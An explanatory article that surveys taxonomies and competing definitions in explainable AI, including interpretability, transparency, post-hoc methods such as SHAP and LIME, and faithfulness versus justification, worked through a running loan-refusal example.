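# Taxonomies of explainable AI: definitions, scope and who should produce explanations

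## What is explainable AI, and what does an explanation involve?

Explainable AI, usually shortened to XAI, is the study of how people can understand what an AI system does and why. Some researchers build models that a person can follow from input to output, while others write separate programs that extract information from models nobody can follow. Psychologists and interface designers also work in the field, because an accurate explanation is of little use to someone who cannot understand it. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a four-year programme on the subject. According to Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, the agency defined explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, characterise their own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. Other definitions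 exist, and researchers disagree even on whether "interpretability" and "explainability" mean the same thing.

### A refused loan

Take a lender that scores every application for a loan by a written rule:

score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments + 1 × years in the job

Lundberg and Lee (2017) observe in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that a simple model is its own best explanation. Suppose a lender gives applicants two points for each 10,000 of income and one for each year in their job, subtracts three for each missed payment, and approves anyone who scores at least 6. An applicant who earns 40,000, has spent three years in her job and has missed two payments scores 8 + 3 − 6 = 5, so the lender refuses her. Anyone who has the rule can see, without a special explanation method, that she fell one point short, that each missed payment lowered her score by three, and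 that another year in the job would have brought her to 6.

Now suppose the lender replaces the rule with a large neural network, a model made of many layers of small calculations. Training adjusts the settings of these calculations until the outputs fit past cases. The network receives the same three numbers and returns the same refusal. But it may have millions of settings, each affects the output only in combination with the rest, and none corresponds to the effect of a missed payment. Even a complete printout of the settings would not tell the applicant why she was refused.

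The explainer is the person or system that gives an explanation, and the explainee is the person who receives it. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) uses both terms in a review of what the field can learn from philosophy and psychology. In the loan case, the explainer could be a loan officer, a program that drafts refusal letters, or the scoring system itself. The explainee is the applicant, though an engineer at the bank or a regulator may ask about the same refusal and need a different answer. The explanandum is what they ask about, which may be this one refusal, the network as a whole, or the past loan records the lender used to train it.

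A system is a black box to an observer who cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, give two reasons for this, taken from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin: the owner keeps the workings secret, or the workings are too complex for anyone to understand. If the lender never publishes its written rule, the rule is a black box to the applicant but not to the lender's staff, while the network is a black box to both. Sokol and Flach treat opacity as a matter of degree that depends on what the observer already knows. For example, an applicant who is uneasy with arithmetic may learn little even from the written rule.

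### Three distinctions between methods

An ante-hoc explanation comes with the model. The lender wrote its scoring rule in a form that people can read, so the rule also serves as the explanation. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run on a model after training, and the lender must rely on this once it has chosen the network. The distinction depends more on what a model is used for than on what kind of model it is. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) classifies decision trees, which are branching sequences of simple questions, as post-hoc explainers when they imitate a black box, but not when they make the predictions themselves.

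A local explanation concerns one output, such as this applicant's score of 5. A global explanation concerns the model as a whole. For the written rule, it would include the fact that a missed payment lowers any applicant's score by three points, and every local explanation can be calculated from the global one. For the network, local and global explanations can differ. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) points out that an input that matters globally may not matter in a particular case, and vice versa. Missed payments might be the main influence on the network's decisions across all the lender's customers and still make no difference to an applicant with a very high income.

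Methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. A model-agnostic method needs only inputs and outputs, so the analyst can submit altered applications and record the decisions. It would work on the rule, the network or even a human loan officer. A model-specific method uses the internals of a particular kind of model, such as the branches of a decision tree. The same idea can take both forms. Lundberg and Lee, for example, offer a version of their method for any model and faster versions for particular types.

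*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a taxonomy of methods for software that analyses tissue images, treats the three distinctions as independent, so a method's place on one does not determine its place on the others. In practice, most methods in that specialty are post-hoc, model-specific and local. The distinctions are not fully independent, however, because an explanation that is part of one model's own computation can hardly work on every model, so few methods could be both ante-hoc and model-agnostic. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for reasoning over decision trees, avoids this problem by applying the model-specific/model-agnostic and local/global distinctions only to post-hoc methods.

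### Four kinds of method

Feature attribution gives each input, or feature, a number for its influence on the output. The applicant would see a positive or negative number for each of income, missed payments and years in the job. LIME, by Ribeiro and colleagues, calculates these numbers by making many altered copies of the application and fitting a simple weighted sum of the features to the network's outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. SHAP, by Lundberg and Lee, measures how much the expected score changes as each input becomes known, and averages that change over every order in which the inputs could be revealed.

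A surrogate model is a simple model that an analyst fits to imitate a complex one, such as a short decision tree that the lender's staff can read in place of the network. *ReasonX* requires such a tree to reproduce the black box's predictions closely enough to stand in for it, either everywhere or near the case in question.

A counterfactual explanation states a change in the inputs that would have led to a different decision. For example, if the applicant had earned 45,000, with everything else the same, she would have scored 6 and got the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) also use a refused loan as an example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They look for small changes, allow several alternatives to be presented together, and don't need access to the model's internal logic.

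A saliency map ranks the pixels of an image by their influence on a model's score. It would be useful to the lender only if the network also read images, such as scanned payslips. The map could then show whether the salary figure or the letterhead influenced the score. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computes the map from the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each pixel changes. Computing the gradient this way requires access to the network.

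These kinds of explanation overlap. LIME's weighted sum is a small surrogate model that is accurate near one application, and a saliency map is a feature attribution whose features are pixels.

### The steps in producing an explanation

"Producing an explanation" can mean extracting information from the model, selecting what matters, presenting it, or reasoning from it to understanding. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) bases its framework on separating such tasks. An analyst reads the evidence and gives an account of it to someone else, who reads that account with different background knowledge.

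Extraction already involves choices. Suppose the network has learned the old rule exactly, though nobody at the lender knows this, and an analyst runs SHAP on the refusal. Lundberg and Lee show that if a model is a weighted sum and its inputs vary independently, each attribution equals the weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. The analyst chooses the comparison group used to calculate that average. The table shows the calculation for two invented groups. The first is all applicants, who average an income of 50,000, one missed payment and four years in the job. The second is first-time borrowers, who average an income of 30,000, no missed payments and one year in the job.

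| Input | Applicant's value | Weight | Attribution against all applicants | Attribution against first-time borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (tens of thousands) | 4 | 2 | −2 | +2 |
| Missed payments | 2 | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| Years in the job | 3 | 1 | −1 | +2 |
| From average score to hers | | | 11 − 6 = 5 | 7 − 2 = 5 |

Both columns are correct, but her income counts against her in one and for her in the other. Zhong therefore wants the comparison population recorded with the numbers. He calls the output of such a computation "candidate evidence" because running the computation is not yet an act of understanding.

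The next step is to select among the causes. Miller reports that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They pick out one or two causes, and their choice depends on a contrast, since someone who asks why a thing happened usually has in mind something else that they expected instead. Suppose the applicant asks why the lender refused her but approved a neighbour with the same income and the same years in the job but no missed payments. The answer is her missed payments, and the explanation can leave out everything the two have in common. If she asks how to get approved next year, the missed payments are a poor thing to select, although they have the largest number in both columns, because she cannot undo them. Wachter and colleagues similarly say that the smallest change is not always the most helpful one to report, and that its relevance depends partly on whether the person can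 bring it about.

Presentation turns the selection into a sentence, a ranked list or a bar chart. Under Zhong's condition, this step may choose, order and word claims already on record but may not add new ones. A refusal letter that gave low income as the reason would break the condition if the analyst had worked from the first-time borrowers' column, however natural the letter sounded. An explanation can therefore lose its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what produced the output, even when the extraction was sound.

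Someone still has to reason from the letter or the numbers to an understanding of the decision. Sokol and Flach define explainability as this reasoning, applied to transparent insights into the system in light of the explainee's background knowledge. Either the explainer or the explainee may do it. A person can trace a decision through a small decision tree unaided, but most people need an algorithm's help with a very deep one, for instance to find a similar case on a neighbouring branch with a different outcome. The reasoning can also go wrong when the display is accurate. Sokol and Flach cite a finding by Bell and colleagues that people without technical training, looking at a drawing of a decision tree, wrongly assumed that the question at the top was the most important. The loan applicant could make a similar mistake with SHAP. If she sees attributions that add up to −6, she might think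 she missed approval by six points, when she missed it by one. SHAP measures her distance from an average, not from the lender's threshold.

Miller calls extracting and displaying a chain of causes causal attribution, which is "not (necessarily) an explanation", and he thinks that much work in the field has gone into this part, often the easiest. His distinction may be too strict for an engineer, who can do the remaining steps alone, but it seems right for the applicant. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, cite the psychologist Denis Hilton's similar point that someone explains something to someone, so an account with no recipient is incomplete. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) adds a phase after the recipient has understood the explanation, which compares the agent's performance before and after the explanation and uses an optimisation algorithm to adjust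 the earlier steps. Disputes over whether developers, interface designers, users or the systems themselves should explain depend partly on which of these tasks the disputants have in mind.

### From expert systems to DARPA

Expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists, already had explanation facilities in the 1970s. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues), a revised version of a 1977 paper, describes the one in MYCIN, which advised doctors on infections. A doctor prompted to say whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital could type WHY to see the rule that needed the answer, or HOW to see the rules behind an earlier conclusion. Because the knowledge was already stored as rules, explaining could amount to printing them in English. Gunning and Aha judged that such traces fell short of what users needed for comprehension,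 and that the systems were too brittle for the real world. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) reports that expert systems lost their popularity in the 1990s, and traces the abbreviation XAI to a 2004 paper by van Lent and colleagues. Machine learning then brought models that performed well but had no rules to print. DARPA formulated its XAI programme in 2015 and presented it to prospective bidders in August 2016, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). The slides from that day, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), divide the work into explainable models, the explanation interface and the psychology of explanation. Research began in May 2017, with eleven teams on models and interfaces and one on psychology, and the programme ended in 2021. Miller was already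 writing of a resurgence in explainable AI in 2018, and methods have multiplied since. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* draws on 30 surveys from 2022 onwards, which together cover more than 100 algorithms.

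## What do interpretability, explainability and transparency mean?

By 2016, researchers were already claiming that some kinds of model were interpretable and others were not, often without defining the word. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) concluded from the literature that the term was ill-defined and the claims had a "quasi-scientific character". He rejected the alternative, that everyone agreed on a definition nobody had written down. Several authors have since proposed conflicting definitions. Sokol and Flach list seventeen terms that researchers often use interchangeably, and they find that some definitions merely swap one term for another, such as saying that something is explainable when we can interpret it.

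The published definitions differ on whether the neural network can be transparent and whether the written loan rule it replaced belongs to explainable AI, though everyone would agree that the rule is easier to understand.

### Understanding how a model works

Lipton sorts the existing ideas into two groups. Transparency concerns "how does the model work?" Post-hoc interpretability concerns "what else can the model tell me?" and includes verbal explanations, visualisations, local explanations and comparisons with similar cases. He admits that the division is not absolute, since some post-hoc methods are used to examine what a model's parameters (its internal settings) do.

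Lipton recognises three levels of transparency. The first is simulatability, which a model has if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A person can do this for the loan rule, which needs only three multiplications, a sum and a comparison with 6, but not for the network, which has millions of settings. "Reasonable" is subjective, but Lipton thinks human capacity is too limited for this to matter much. He also points out that a decision tree may be far too large to take in even though the path for any one applicant is short, so simulatability might need separate measures for the size of the model and the length of a single calculation.

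Decomposability requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. In the loan rule, the −3 means that a missed payment deducts three points. The network's inputs are the same three numbers, so they meet the requirement, but its settings do not. Even a weight with an obvious meaning can mislead. In Lipton's example of a linear model (a weighted sum of its inputs) that predicts flu, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. If the lender fitted its weights to past loans, the point for each year in the job could similarly shrink or change sign once the model included the applicant's age.

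The third level, algorithmic transparency, concerns the learning procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on a new dataset. Deep learning had no such guarantee when Lipton wrote. The hand-written loan rule has no learning procedure, so this level would apply only if the lender fitted the weights to its records.

Some real credit scores resemble the loan rule. Lipton reports that FICO, an American credit-scoring company, trains its models by logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, and that it cites interpretability as a reason. The inputs include debt ratio and the number of late payments. But a linear model is not simulatable if it has thousands of inputs, or decomposable if its inputs are heavily engineered. Linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to match the accuracy of a deep network,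 which can work from raw data that people recognise. Lipton therefore denies that linear models are always more interpretable than deep networks. People have none of the three kinds of transparency. A loan officer can offer only post-hoc explanations, and the mental process that produces them may differ from the one that produced her decisions.

Lipton wants these distinctions to make claims checkable. In his view, anyone who calls a model interpretable should say in which sense, and anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation should state its objective and show that the explanation meets it.

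Lipton's three levels are still in use, but their meanings sometimes differ from his. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses "algorithmic transparency" for models whose mathematical process from input to output can be fully inspected. Suppose the lender publishes every setting of its network, along with the code to run it. Anyone could then check each multiplication that led to the applicant's refusal, so the network is algorithmically transparent if we read that definition literally. It is not algorithmically transparent in Lipton's sense, because the published settings don't show that training will work again on next year's loans. The network is also still impossible to simulate by hand.

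### Understanding a decision

Miller defines interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision" and uses "explainability" as a synonym. Explanation, which he follows Lipton in treating as post-hoc, is one way to reach that understanding. Another is to build a system whose decisions are easier to understand in the first place. He distinguishes interpretability and explanation from justification, which gives reasons why a decision is good.

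Under this definition, neither loan model has a fixed degree of interpretability. The rule's interpretability depends on how well the reader can do arithmetic. The network is barely interpretable on its own. But if an analyst correctly tells the applicant that the network would have approved her without the missed payments, she understands the cause of her refusal better. The decision is then more interpretable to her, although the network has not changed and is no more transparent in Lipton's terms.

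Miller uses the distinction between interpretability and explanation to show where the research he reviews applies. His review covers how people work out causes and how they present explanations to each other. The research on presenting explanations applies only to explanation, while the research on working out causes can also help designers build systems that are easier to understand.

Miller credits his definition to Biran and Cotton (2017), in *Explanation and justification in machine learning*, but Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, report their view differently. They quote Biran and Cotton as calling a system interpretable if a human can understand its operations "either through introspection or through a produced explanation". That is a yes-or-no test of a system's operations, whereas Miller's wording allows degrees and concerns a decision. An accurate account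 of one refusal could therefore satisfy Miller's wording to some degree without making the network's operations understandable. Sokol and Flach add to the confusion by giving the "degree to which" phrase as a definition of explainability. Miller equates the two terms, but the change matters to anyone who distinguishes them.

In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) distinguish interpretation from explanation, defining both as products of analysis rather than traits of a model. An interpretation maps an abstract concept, such as a class the model predicts, into a domain that people can make sense of, such as images or text. An explanation is the collection of features in that domain that contributed to one decision. Both give what they call a functional understanding of the model, which is an understanding of how it behaves but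 not of its inner workings.

To interpret what the network has learned about refusals, an analyst could look for a prototype, the applicant it would refuse most confidently. The simplest version of the search maximises

log p(refused | x) − λ‖x‖²

where x stands for the applicant's three values, p is the model's probability of refusal, and the second term penalises large values, with λ setting how heavily. The loan rule shows what can go wrong. If the lender converted its score into a probability that rises smoothly as the score falls, the search would move in the direction that lowers the score fastest. It would return an applicant with some missed payments, a negative income and a negative number of years in the job. Montavon and colleagues note that prototypes found this way often look unnatural. One of their remedies replaces the penalty with log p(x), a measure of how likely such a case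 is to occur in the data. The search then favours an applicant who is both easy to refuse and likely to exist.

To explain why a particular applicant was refused, the analyst gives each input a relevance score. One method squares the rate at which the output changes with that input. For the loan rule, this gives 4 for income, 9 for missed payments and 1 for years in the job, whoever the applicant is. Montavon and colleagues object that this method explains what would raise or lower the applicant's score, not the score itself. Another method multiplies each rate by the applicant's value for that input, which gives 8, −6 and 3. These add up to her score of 5. Relevance scores calculated this way also add up exactly to the output for networks built from straight-line pieces with no constant terms, but only approximately for most others.

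Both loan models allow interpretations and explanations in this sense because people recognise their inputs. If the lender had bought its data as three columns labelled A, B and C, with no key, neither model would allow them. The rule 2A − 3B + C would still be simulatable, but nobody could say what had counted against the applicant. Montavon and colleagues give undocumented features as an example of a domain that is not interpretable, and Lipton's definition of decomposability also excludes them.

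Montavon and colleagues want these tools mainly for checking whether an accurate model relies on the right features or on accidental correlations in its data. A functional understanding may well be enough for that. If the relevance scores showed that the network relied heavily on an irrelevant input, the lender would have a reason to investigate before anyone had traced the internal calculations.

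### A trait of the model or an action

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI): Concepts, Taxonomies, Opportunities and Challenges toward Responsible AI*, complain that researchers use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. They define interpretability, which they also call "transparency", as a passive characteristic: the level at which a model makes sense to an observer. They define explainability as an active characteristic that covers anything a model does to clarify its internal functions. The loan rule is interpretable because people can read it, while the network is not interpretable but can become explainable.

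Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe explaining as something the model does, which does not quite fit how explanations are usually produced. SHAP, for instance, is a separate program that an analyst runs on the network, rather than an action by the network. The difficulty seems to come from how they build their definition. They begin with a dictionary that defines an explanation as the details or reasons "that someone gives" to make something clear, and they replace "someone" with "a model". They then add an audience, because people differ in what they find clear. Under the resulting definition, an explainable model is one that supplies enough information about its own workings for a particular audience to follow them easily. The audience is a useful addition, but replacing "someone" makes the model the explainer by definition, when in practice the explainer may be a loan officer.

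Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also use the active and passive labels inconsistently. Their glossary defines interpretability as the ability to explain, or to provide meaning in understandable terms, which sounds active. They call a model transparent if people can understand it by itself, and they divide such models by Lipton's three levels. They adopt explainability as the broader concept, reasoning that a model can be explained even if its designers did not make it interpretable. This suits their survey of about 400 contributions, which covers both readable models and methods for explaining unreadable ones.

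*Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) keeps the active and passive labels but says more clearly who does what. An observer interprets a system by assigning meaning to its parts. Explaining means producing details or reasons that are easier for the observer to interpret. On this account, a chart of attributions is a new object that the applicant interprets instead of the network. She may find the chart simple even though the network is still just as hard to interpret.

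Interpretability may not guarantee explainability either. Čyras and colleagues say that some modern techniques in automated reasoning, which works with explicit symbols and rules, are interpretable but difficult to explain. For example, a lender might state thousands of lending conditions in plain English. Its staff could understand each condition but still struggle to say why no loan satisfies them all for a particular applicant.

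Čyras and colleagues found "transparency" even more confusing. Some authors use it to mean that users can see part of a system's inner state, while others use it as an umbrella term for both interpretability and explainability. Čyras and colleagues settle on a meaning close to interpretability, except that a transparent system only needs the characteristics that would make interpretation possible, whether or not anyone interprets it. They count decision trees as transparent, but not neural networks of any substantial size, and add that interpreting a decision tree can still take work.

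### Interpretable by design, or transparent through explanation

The umbrella sense comes from Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*. They define transparent AI as a system that provides information about its decision-making processes. The two approaches they describe are interpretable AI, which uses models simple enough for people to understand, and explainable AI, which explains complex models' predictions to people. The lender could therefore achieve transparency with the written rule, or with the network and a suitable explanation.

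Mohseni and colleagues distinguish the transparency of a whole system from the interpretability of the model inside it. A loan applicant, for example, deals with an online form and a refusal letter as well as the model. If she can learn enough from the form and letter about how the lender reached its decision, the system can be transparent even if nobody can interpret the model.

They reviewed 226 papers from machine learning, data visualisation and human-computer interaction, and wanted a vocabulary that would help teams from these fields design and evaluate systems together. They could not rely much on existing usage. Machine-learning researchers often say "interpretable machine learning technique" when they mean a way to explain a model that is not interpretable. Some researchers in human-computer interaction treat "transparent system" and "explainable system" as synonyms, while others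 object that people can explain a system without knowing how each bit flows through it.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that building an interpretable model and explaining a black box do not achieve the same goal. She calls a model interpretable only if its designers restrict its form to make it useful to someone or consistent with what people know about its subject. Such a model provides its own explanation, which is faithful to what the model computes. She offers no all-purpose definition because useful restrictions differ by domain.

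Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, would call the loan rule a scoring system, which is a linear model with few inputs and whole-number weights. Using few inputs often makes a model more interpretable for data of this kind, but few people would find an image classifier interpretable because it looked at only a handful of pixels. Even for loans, using fewer inputs is not always better. Rudin and colleagues suggest that a lender might prefer to combine several small models, each covering a matter such as length of credit or history of default. They cite the observation that people resist explanations of complex relations that seem too simple.

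In their typical set-up, training minimises the model's average error plus a penalty for being hard to interpret. A constant sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for a lower penalty. The developer can also impose conditions that the model must meet. For instance, they might penalise every extra input and require that a higher income never reduce the score.

The lender's network has no restrictions of this kind, so it is not interpretable in Rudin's sense. Other neural networks can be. Rudin and colleagues count some image-recognition networks as interpretable because their designers built them to compare parts of a new image with parts of earlier ones. Interpretability is also a matter of degree. If the lender redesigned its network so that a higher income could never hurt an applicant, the network would become slightly more interpretable. The most interpretable models are those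 in which people understand how all the variables work together.

Rudin would also rename the output of post-hoc methods. She says that "explanation" commonly refers to a surrogate model. One of her examples is the statement that, according to the black box, people who are behind on their current credit are more likely to default on a new loan. This describes a pattern in the predictions without showing how the black box computed them, so she would call it a "trend" or a "summary of predictions". She wants developers to look for an interpretable model before they try to explain a black box. Rudin and colleagues therefore deny that interpretable machine learning is part of XAI.

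### The 2026 glossary

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) adopt much of this usage in the glossary of *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper with nearly fifty authors. They limit explainable AI to work that explains a black box with a second, approximate model or a measure of each variable's importance. Interpretable AI means a "glass box" that developers and domain experts can understand directly. Its defining feature is transparency, which means that people can both see and understand the model's internal logic.

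The loan rule is therefore not explainable AI, and the network is not transparent, no matter how well the refusal letter explains the decision. Mohseni and colleagues would disagree about the network. The glossary's definition of explainable AI is also narrower than DARPA's, because DARPA's programme included building explainable models as well as explaining existing ones.

Afroogh and colleagues go further than restricting the term to post-hoc methods. They reason that if a second model were completely faithful to the first, the first would no longer be a black box and would need no explaining. An explanation of a black box is therefore either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. Rudin argues for a similar conclusion, but Afroogh and colleagues make it part of their definition. A researcher who thought a post-hoc method had faithfully explained the lender's network would have to either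 say that the network had become interpretable or reject the glossary.

They present their definitions as provisional. They say that loose terminology lets defenders of XAI shift their position when critics evaluate it, and that fixed definitions make that harder. This is a fair reason to define terms within one paper, but their criticisms then apply only to work that fits their definition, which excludes much of what other authors call explainable AI.

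The glossary is more flexible than Rudin's usage because it makes opacity depend on the observer, as Sokol and Flach do, and allows opacity to be temporary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how the network's components combine to produce its decisions. If they succeeded, the network could become interpretable even though nobody designed it to be. However, the glossary calls mechanistic interpretability an "explanation attempt", while a separate entry uses that phrase for efforts to make decisions understandable to end-users and contrasts such efforts with studying how a model works from the inside.

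### Where the verdicts conflict

The table shows whether each loan model meets each definition, assuming that people can read the rule and that an analyst can run methods such as SHAP on the network.

| Source | Term | Written rule | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | Simulatable | Yes | No |
| Lipton | Decomposable | Yes | No, although its inputs are meaningful |
| Lipton | Algorithmically transparent | Does not apply unless the lender fits the weights to data | No |
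| *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* | Algorithmically transparent | Yes | Arguably, if the lender publishes it |
| Miller | Interpretable or explainable | Highly, to someone who can do the arithmetic | Slightly, and more so with a good explanation |
| Biran and Cotton | Interpretable | Yes, by inspection | Only if an explanation makes its operations understandable |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Interpretable or transparent | Yes | No |
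| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Explainable | Yes, if displaying the rule counts as giving reasons | Yes, if a method makes it clear to the audience |
| Montavon and colleagues | Open to interpretation and explanation | Yes | Yes |
| Mohseni and colleagues | Transparent | Yes, as a simple model | Yes, with suitable explanations |
| Rudin and colleagues | Interpretable | Yes | No, unless redesigned under suitable restrictions |
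| Afroogh and colleagues | Explainable AI | No | Yes, with a post-hoc approximation |
| Afroogh and colleagues | Transparent | Yes | No, unless people come to understand its workings |

Some of these conflicts are only apparent. Mohseni and colleagues call a system transparent, while Lipton calls a model opaque, so both can be right about the same lender. Other conflicts remain even when authors describe the same object. These are clearest if the lender publishes its network and keeps its rule secret.

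Anyone can inspect the published network, but nobody can understand how it works. It is therefore transparent only if transparency means access alone. Afroogh and colleagues require both access and comprehension, so the network is not transparent by their definition.

The secret rule has the opposite problem, because the applicant could follow it but cannot see it. It has the restricted form that Rudin and colleagues require of an interpretable model, but they also classify proprietary formulas as black boxes and describe interpretable machine learning as creating models that are not black boxes. The rule therefore seems interpretable by one part of their account but not by another. This conflict would be resolved if they specified who is trying to understand the rule.

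These cases are easier to describe if each term has a separate meaning. Transparency can mean access to how a system works, whether or not a particular person understands it. This is narrower than Lipton's meaning, which includes understanding, but it makes the published network unambiguously transparent. Interpretability can keep Miller's meaning, the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision. Explainability can then mean that the system, or a method added to it, can account for its behaviour to a person.

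By these definitions, the published network is transparent but hardly interpretable, and it is explainable only as far as some post-hoc method succeeds. The secret rule is interpretable to the lender's staff but not transparent to the applicant. It is still explainable to her, because a loan officer could tell her that each missed payment lowered her score by three points without showing her the rest of the formula.

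## How does a justification differ from an explanation?

Suppose the refused applicant asks the lender why it turned her down. The lender could reply that she scored 5 when she needed 6, and that her two missed payments took six points off her score. Or it could reply that people with two missed payments default more often than other borrowers. The first reply describes how the lender reached its decision, while the second gives a reason to think the decision was good.

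Miller, following Biran and Cotton, calls the second kind of reply a justification, which need not describe the process that produced the decision. Suppose the lender's network ignored missed payments and refused the applicant because of her income. The statement about default rates would still be true and might be a good reason to refuse her, but it would have played no part in the refusal.

Justification and explanation are easy to confuse because "why" can mean either "how come?" or "what for?", a distinction Miller cites from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Physics explains how planets came to be round, but their roundness has no purpose, whereas designers made ball bearings round for a purpose. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) similarly describes a justification as teleological (appealing to a purpose) rather than mechanistic. In the paper's example,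 a self-driving car justifies stopping for a pedestrian as the lawful and safe thing to do, without describing how it turned its input into that decision.

The same fact can sometimes serve as both a justification and an explanation. If the lender's staff chose the weight of −3 after studying default rates, those rates explain why the rule has that weight, although the thing being explained is now the rule's design rather than this refusal. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, define justifications as good reasons for a decision and explanations as the actual reasons. They accept that the two can coincide, but think that in explainable AI the two very often differ.

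Other authors distinguish the two differently or not at all. *The human-AI relationship in decision-making* (2021) found one paper that used "justification" as a synonym for explanation, another that treated it as a type of explanation, and a third that kept the two separate. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), which takes its definitions from law, treats explanation as part of justification. Under this definition, a decision-maker must give the main reasons for a decision and also show that it was right and just, so the lender would need to give both replies.

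### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation differs from a justification in that it must be faithful to what produced the output. A justification makes no claim about that process, so it can be true and relevant without being faithful. It misleads only when someone offers it, or takes it, as the cause of the output.

This mistake is easy to make because a false account can sound right. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an account. For example, a program trained on human-written explanations will learn to produce convincing text, but nothing in that training ties the text to the model's computation. The reasons language models give for their answers raise the same problem, and *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) describes them as "plausible by default". Jacovi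 and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful account may be the worst case when, say, a judge relies on it to assess a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. If the refusal letter gave the applicant's short time in her job as the reason, she might well believe it, whether or not that input affected the network's decision. Asking borrowers to rate the letter would measure only its plausibility.

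Researchers therefore test explanations against the model, but their tests can give conflicting results. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares several tests, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's support for its decision falls when the tester removes the inputs listed in the explanation, and sufficiency measures how much support remains when the tester keeps only those inputs.

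If the two tests are scored yes or no, they give opposite results on the written loan rule. Suppose the letter gives missed payments as the reason for the refusal, and the tester "removes" an input by replacing it with the average for all applicants (an income of 50,000, one missed payment and four years in the job). Replacing only her missed payments raises her score from 5 to 8, so the refusal depended on them. Keeping her missed payments and replacing the other two inputs also gives 8 (10 − 6 + 4), so an otherwise average applicant with her missed payments would not have been refused. The letter is faithful if it means that the lender would have approved her with an average payment record, but not if it means that her record alone was enough to refuse her.

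Shanklin and colleagues conclude that neither test is correct in general. A faithful explanation must make an accurate claim about the model, but what a list of important inputs claims depends on how the list is used. Their main example is the notice that American lenders must send to applicants they refuse. Its reasons must describe factors that the lender actually scored, though the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The notice therefore has to be faithful, but it does not have to justify the decision. The requirement is partly meant to discourage discrimination, which it could not do if lenders could give an innocent reason that played no part in the decision.

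### Sheh and Monteath's three dimensions

Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, classify explanations by source, depth and scope to match the explanations an application needs with those a technique can provide. They posted the paper in 2026, but its latest references date from 2018, so its remarks about what the field neglects describe an earlier period.

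| Dimension | Value | Example from the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Post-hoc rationalisation | An analyst submits altered applications to the network and infers that missed payments counted against her |
| Source | Introspective | The written rule shows a deduction of six points |
| Depth | Attribute | Her missed payments lowered her score |
| Depth | Model | Missed payments carry a weight of −3 because of the loan records used to set it |
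| Scope | Justification | Why the lender refused this applicant |
| Scope | Teaching | An extra 15,000 of income offsets one missed payment for any applicant |

An explanation's source is where its information comes from. An introspective explanation comes from the process that made the decision and keeps that process's symbolic meaning, while a post-hoc rationalisation uses only what an outside observer could know. Many explanations fall between these extremes. Sheh and Monteath admit that even a printout of a network's weights is introspective in a sense, though it is rarely useful.

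An explanation's depth depends on how far back it goes. An attribute explanation takes the model as given. It may identify only which inputs mattered, as a saliency map does, or it may also describe how the model used them. A model explanation goes back to the training data or background knowledge. If a military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon, the people in charge will want a model explanation, because it may show where else the system will make the same mistake.

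Sheh and Monteath classify explanations by scope, calling an explanation a justification if it concerns a specific decision or group of decisions, and teaching if it has a wider purpose. The reply that the applicant scored 5 and needed 6 is therefore a justification in their sense, although in Miller's sense it is an explanation and not a justification. Sheh and Monteath's usage is closer to the common distinction between local and global explanations.

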